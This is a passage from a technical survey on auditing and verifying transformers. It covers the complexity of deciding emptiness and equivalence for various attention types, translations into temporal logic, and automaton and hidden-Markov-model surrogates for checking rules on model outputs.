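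Σ (bₖcₖ + (1 − bₖ)(1 − cₖ)),

which counts the matching bits. Column 10 scores 2 against an earlier 10 and 1 against 11. Since ties go to the rightmost candidate, the layer picks the most recent cell with the same number. The transformer can now compare each cell with its neighbours to the left and in the previous row. Its size is polynomial in N, but a row has 2ᴺ cells.

These comparisons are enough to check a computation. Each row can record the memory of a simple computer, and each cell depends only on nearby cells in the previous row. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts from zero to the largest number that fits in 2ⁿ bits. Its record has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows, which is more than 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10⁷⁷ for n = 8. The transformer that accepts this record has size polynomial in n.

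The other formalisms need far more space to describe the same strings:

- **Automata.** The shortest string that an automaton accepts never visits a state twice, so it is shorter than the number of states. The automaton therefore needs at least about 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is doubly exponential.
- **RNNs.** An RNN with 2ᵏᴰ configurations can match this only if kD is at least about 2ⁿ, so its size is exponential.
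- **LTL.** If a formula accepts anything, it accepts a string whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size. The formula therefore has exponential size too.

Like the DNNF lower bounds, these bounds concern size alone and don't depend on whether P equals NP.

### Translating transformers into temporal logic

A hard-attention transformer can always be translated into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every value in the computation needs only polynomially many bits, because hard attention copies vectors instead of averaging them. Each layer therefore has at most exponentially many possible vectors. For each layer and each vector v, they write a formula that holds wherever the layer outputs v.

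When a layer attends to earlier positions and breaks ties to the right, it combines a position's own vector u with a copied vector a if the current position has u, some earlier position has a, every position between the two scores lower than a, and no position before the earlier one scores higher than a. The operator "since" expresses exactly this pattern. In the payment example, the formula for a payment that copies an approval reduces to "other since approval".

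The complete formula has at most exponential size, which improves on an earlier doubly exponential translation. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size.

### Hardness without an unproved assumption

The same construction lets a transformer check the record of any computation that uses exponential memory, so testing emptiness is at least as hard as predicting whether such a computation accepts. The translation into LTL gives a matching upper bound, because a program can test whether any input satisfies an LTL formula using memory polynomial in the formula's size. Emptiness is therefore complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Equivalence is also EXPSPACE-complete, since a transformer accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

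Unlike most hardness results on the Boolean map, this one does not assume that P ≠ NP. It follows from the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, which proves that programs with exponential memory can solve strictly more problems than programs with polynomial memory. In outline, a program with exponential memory can take the code of any program limited to polynomial memory, run that program on its own code, and output the opposite answer. Its answer therefore differs from that of every such program on at least one input.

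Every problem in P or NP can be solved in polynomial memory, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides emptiness for these transformers, even if P = NP. A polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver is not enough either, although it is enough for many audit questions about forests and Boolean networks. The theorem shows that emptiness takes at least exponential time, but the claim that it takes doubly exponential time depends on unproved assumptions.

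As with forests, the result describes the worst case, and ordinary training may not produce transformers with such counters.

### Other kinds of attention

Small changes to the attention mechanism can make emptiness easier to decide, or make it undecidable. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that emptiness is easier to decide if every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left. Such a layer retrieves the earliest match instead of the most recent one, so it can't look up the previous row.

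Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that average over all positions with the highest score and receive detailed information about each position's number. Emptiness is undecidable for these transformers, so no program answers correctly for every one of them. The strings in their proof also describe a grid, but each row can be one cell longer than the last, so the recorded computation has no memory limit. Emptiness remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

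Fixed precision makes the problem decidable again. If the position information also repeats periodically, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that any long accepted string can be shortened by cutting out pieces and still be accepted. So if the transformer accepts any string, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and a program can in principle try every string up to that length.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that emptiness is undecidable for a much simpler design, with two layers of softmax attention and no positional information. These transformers can check any polynomial equation about how often each token occurs. A test for emptiness would therefore decide whether such equations have whole-number solutions, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this.

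Even a language that compares only sums of counts can express multiplication. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study C-RASP, a small programming language that matches softmax transformers whose attention is not rounded to fixed precision. To express 2 × 3 = 6, they use a string like this:

xx zzyuuv zzyuuv zzyuuv

The program checks that the letters come in this order. It also checks that at each y, the number of z's minus the number of u's so far equals the number of x's, and that at each v, the numbers of z's and u's are equal. The string then has two x's, three y's and six z's.

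This result limits what an auditor can prove by testing. No program can take the sizes of two such transformers and compute a length L such that the two must be equivalent if they agree on all strings up to length L. If the attention is also rounded to fixed precision, such a length exists but can be exponential. One example with p-bit precision accepts only strings with at least 2ᵖ copies of "a". For p = 32, it rejects every string of up to 4 billion tokens.

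| Recogniser | Is any string accepted? |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | polynomial time |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory) |
| Hard attention that can find the most recent match | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hard attention that finds only the earliest match | in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax attention with fixed precision throughout | in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax attention with unrounded attention | undecidable |

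NEXPTIME is the exponential version of NP, in which the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long.

Undecidability only rules out a method that always succeeds. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate C-RASP programs into a language for embedded systems that existing model checkers can analyse. In one experiment, their tool searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one and used a model checker to prove equivalence or return a counterexample. It succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks, with 10 to 91 seconds of checking per task. The programs came from a search over examples, so the proofs do not apply to any trained transformer.

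### What a context limit changes

A deployed model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many inputs and every question about them is decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string of at most n tokens is NP-complete if running time is measured against n, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in n. The first measure suits an audit better, because running the model on a full context already takes at least n steps.

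Many of the strings behind the EXPSPACE result are too long for a realistic context. A record of a 16-bit counter needs at least 65,536 rows with 16 cells of six symbols each, or about 6.3 million symbols, while a realistic context holds perhaps a million tokens. If input length is limited, an auditor can use a SAT solver again, but the hardness result also depends again on P and NP being different.

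The Boolean map applies here too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token fits in 16 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes 16,000 yes/no features. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such prompts, far too many to try one by one.

A small compiled form may not exist either. An LTL formula can state that the token at a given position is 1, so it can express any CNF over a string of 0s and 1s, and a transformer of polynomial size can compute the same function. One such CNF is the switch formula that contains every 3-SAT instance. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can compile every transformer with a context limit into a small form that lets us quickly check whether the transformer accepts some prompt with given tokens at given positions.

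### Extracting an automaton

If exact compilation is infeasible, an auditor can build a simpler surrogate and query that. The L* algorithm learns an automaton from two kinds of query, which test whether the target accepts a particular string and whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the target. Running the network answers the first kind, but answering the second requires solving the hard equivalence problem. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the proposed automaton with a rough abstraction of an RNN's internal states, and *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts this approach to transformers.

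*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, which outputs a number for each string. The method builds a matrix with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the transformer's output on that beginning followed by that ending. The method then compresses the matrix, whose size grows exponentially with the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings of three tokens give 1.25 × 10¹⁴ rows.

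The surrogate can differ from the network even in simple cases. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on strings from three small automata and measures how often they predict a symbol the automaton allows. They did so 100% of the time for two automata and at best 98.3% of the time for the third. An auditor who used the third automaton as a surrogate would have the exact source of the training data, but the surrogate would still be wrong on about 1.7% of predictions. If such errors were independent, only 18% of 100-token strings would contain none.

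Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, extract automata from neural networks. These automata can also store and compare numbers, such as the last peak in a series of prices. They check exactly whether a small change to a sequence could flip the automaton's decision. If so, they run the network on the changed sequence. If the network's decision flips too, this proves that the network is not robust there. Otherwise, they use the example to improve the automaton. If the automaton passes enough random checks, they accept it with a statistical guarantee that it rarely disagrees with the network on inputs from the same distribution.

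An auditor can therefore transfer some conclusions to the original network but not others:

| Conclusion about the surrogate | What follows for the original network |
|---|---|
| This input breaks the rule | Certain once the auditor has run the network on it |
| No input breaks the rule | Violations are at most as common as disagreements |
| It accepts 30% of inputs | The true rate differs by at most the disagreement rate |
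| It accepts 30% of a group that makes up 5% of inputs | With 1% disagreement overall, the rate may be off by 20 percentage points |
| Two versions are equivalent | They may still differ on rare inputs |

### Hidden Markov models as surrogates

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so a probabilistic surrogate suits it better than a yes/no automaton. A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one. The probability of tokens x₁…xₙ together with states z₁…zₙ is

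p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) × Π p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | zₜ),

where the product runs from t = 2 to n. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that an HMM with h states and V tokens has h² + hV + h parameters. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million.

If an automaton can check a rule, an auditor can compute the exact probability that an HMM's output breaks it. The algorithm tracks the probability of each combination of hidden state and automaton state, much as it would traverse two OBDDs with the same variable order. In the simplest case, an HMM with one hidden state outputs "approval" with probability 0.3, "payment" with 0.2 and "other" with 0.5. After three symbols, the automaton is in "no approval pending" with probability 0.233 and in "approval pending" with 0.405. The log breaks the payment rule with the remaining probability, 0.362.

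Researchers developed these surrogates to control language models. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced the approach, and *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended it. At each step, the program multiplies the language model's probability for a token by the HMM's estimated probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to adapt the HMM to the text so far. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) handles constraints that require a stack, such as correctly nested brackets.

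An HMM can be good enough for control but not for an audit. When it guides generation, the automaton tracks the constraint exactly, so a poor HMM mainly makes the text less natural. In an audit, the HMM's errors directly affect the answer. The auditor can measure them by sampling texts from the language model and averaging the difference between the natural logarithms of the two models' probabilities. If the average is K, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most √(K/2). To guarantee an error below 0.05 with this bound, K must be below 0.005 for the whole text, which is an average of 0.000005 per token for a text of 1,000 tokens.

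### From recognisers to chat systems

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that only a few works address transformer verification. Most of these study recognisers, which differ from deployed chat systems in several ways.

Chat systems sample their output, so *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) treats transformers as distributions over strings. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a system could write any text unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. The useful question is how likely a given text is, and answering it requires counting or estimation.

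A chat system also reads its own output, including any intermediate reasoning. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes that transformers can simulate any computer program if they have unlimited intermediate steps. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove this for softmax transformers that also encode the distance between tokens. Without a limit on the number of steps, no program can decide in general whether such a system will ever give a particular answer.

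If the system can search the web or run code, its behaviour depends on software and data outside the network. A context limit then doesn't make the analysis finite, because the system can store information elsewhere and read it back.

Many audit questions also concern meaning. An automaton can check whether a payment follows an approval, but not whether medical advice is dangerous. A developer can enforce rules about the order of actions by putting a small automaton between the agent and the payment system to block any payment without an approval. An auditor can verify that automaton exactly without analysing the language model, but must also check that the agent has no other way to make payments.
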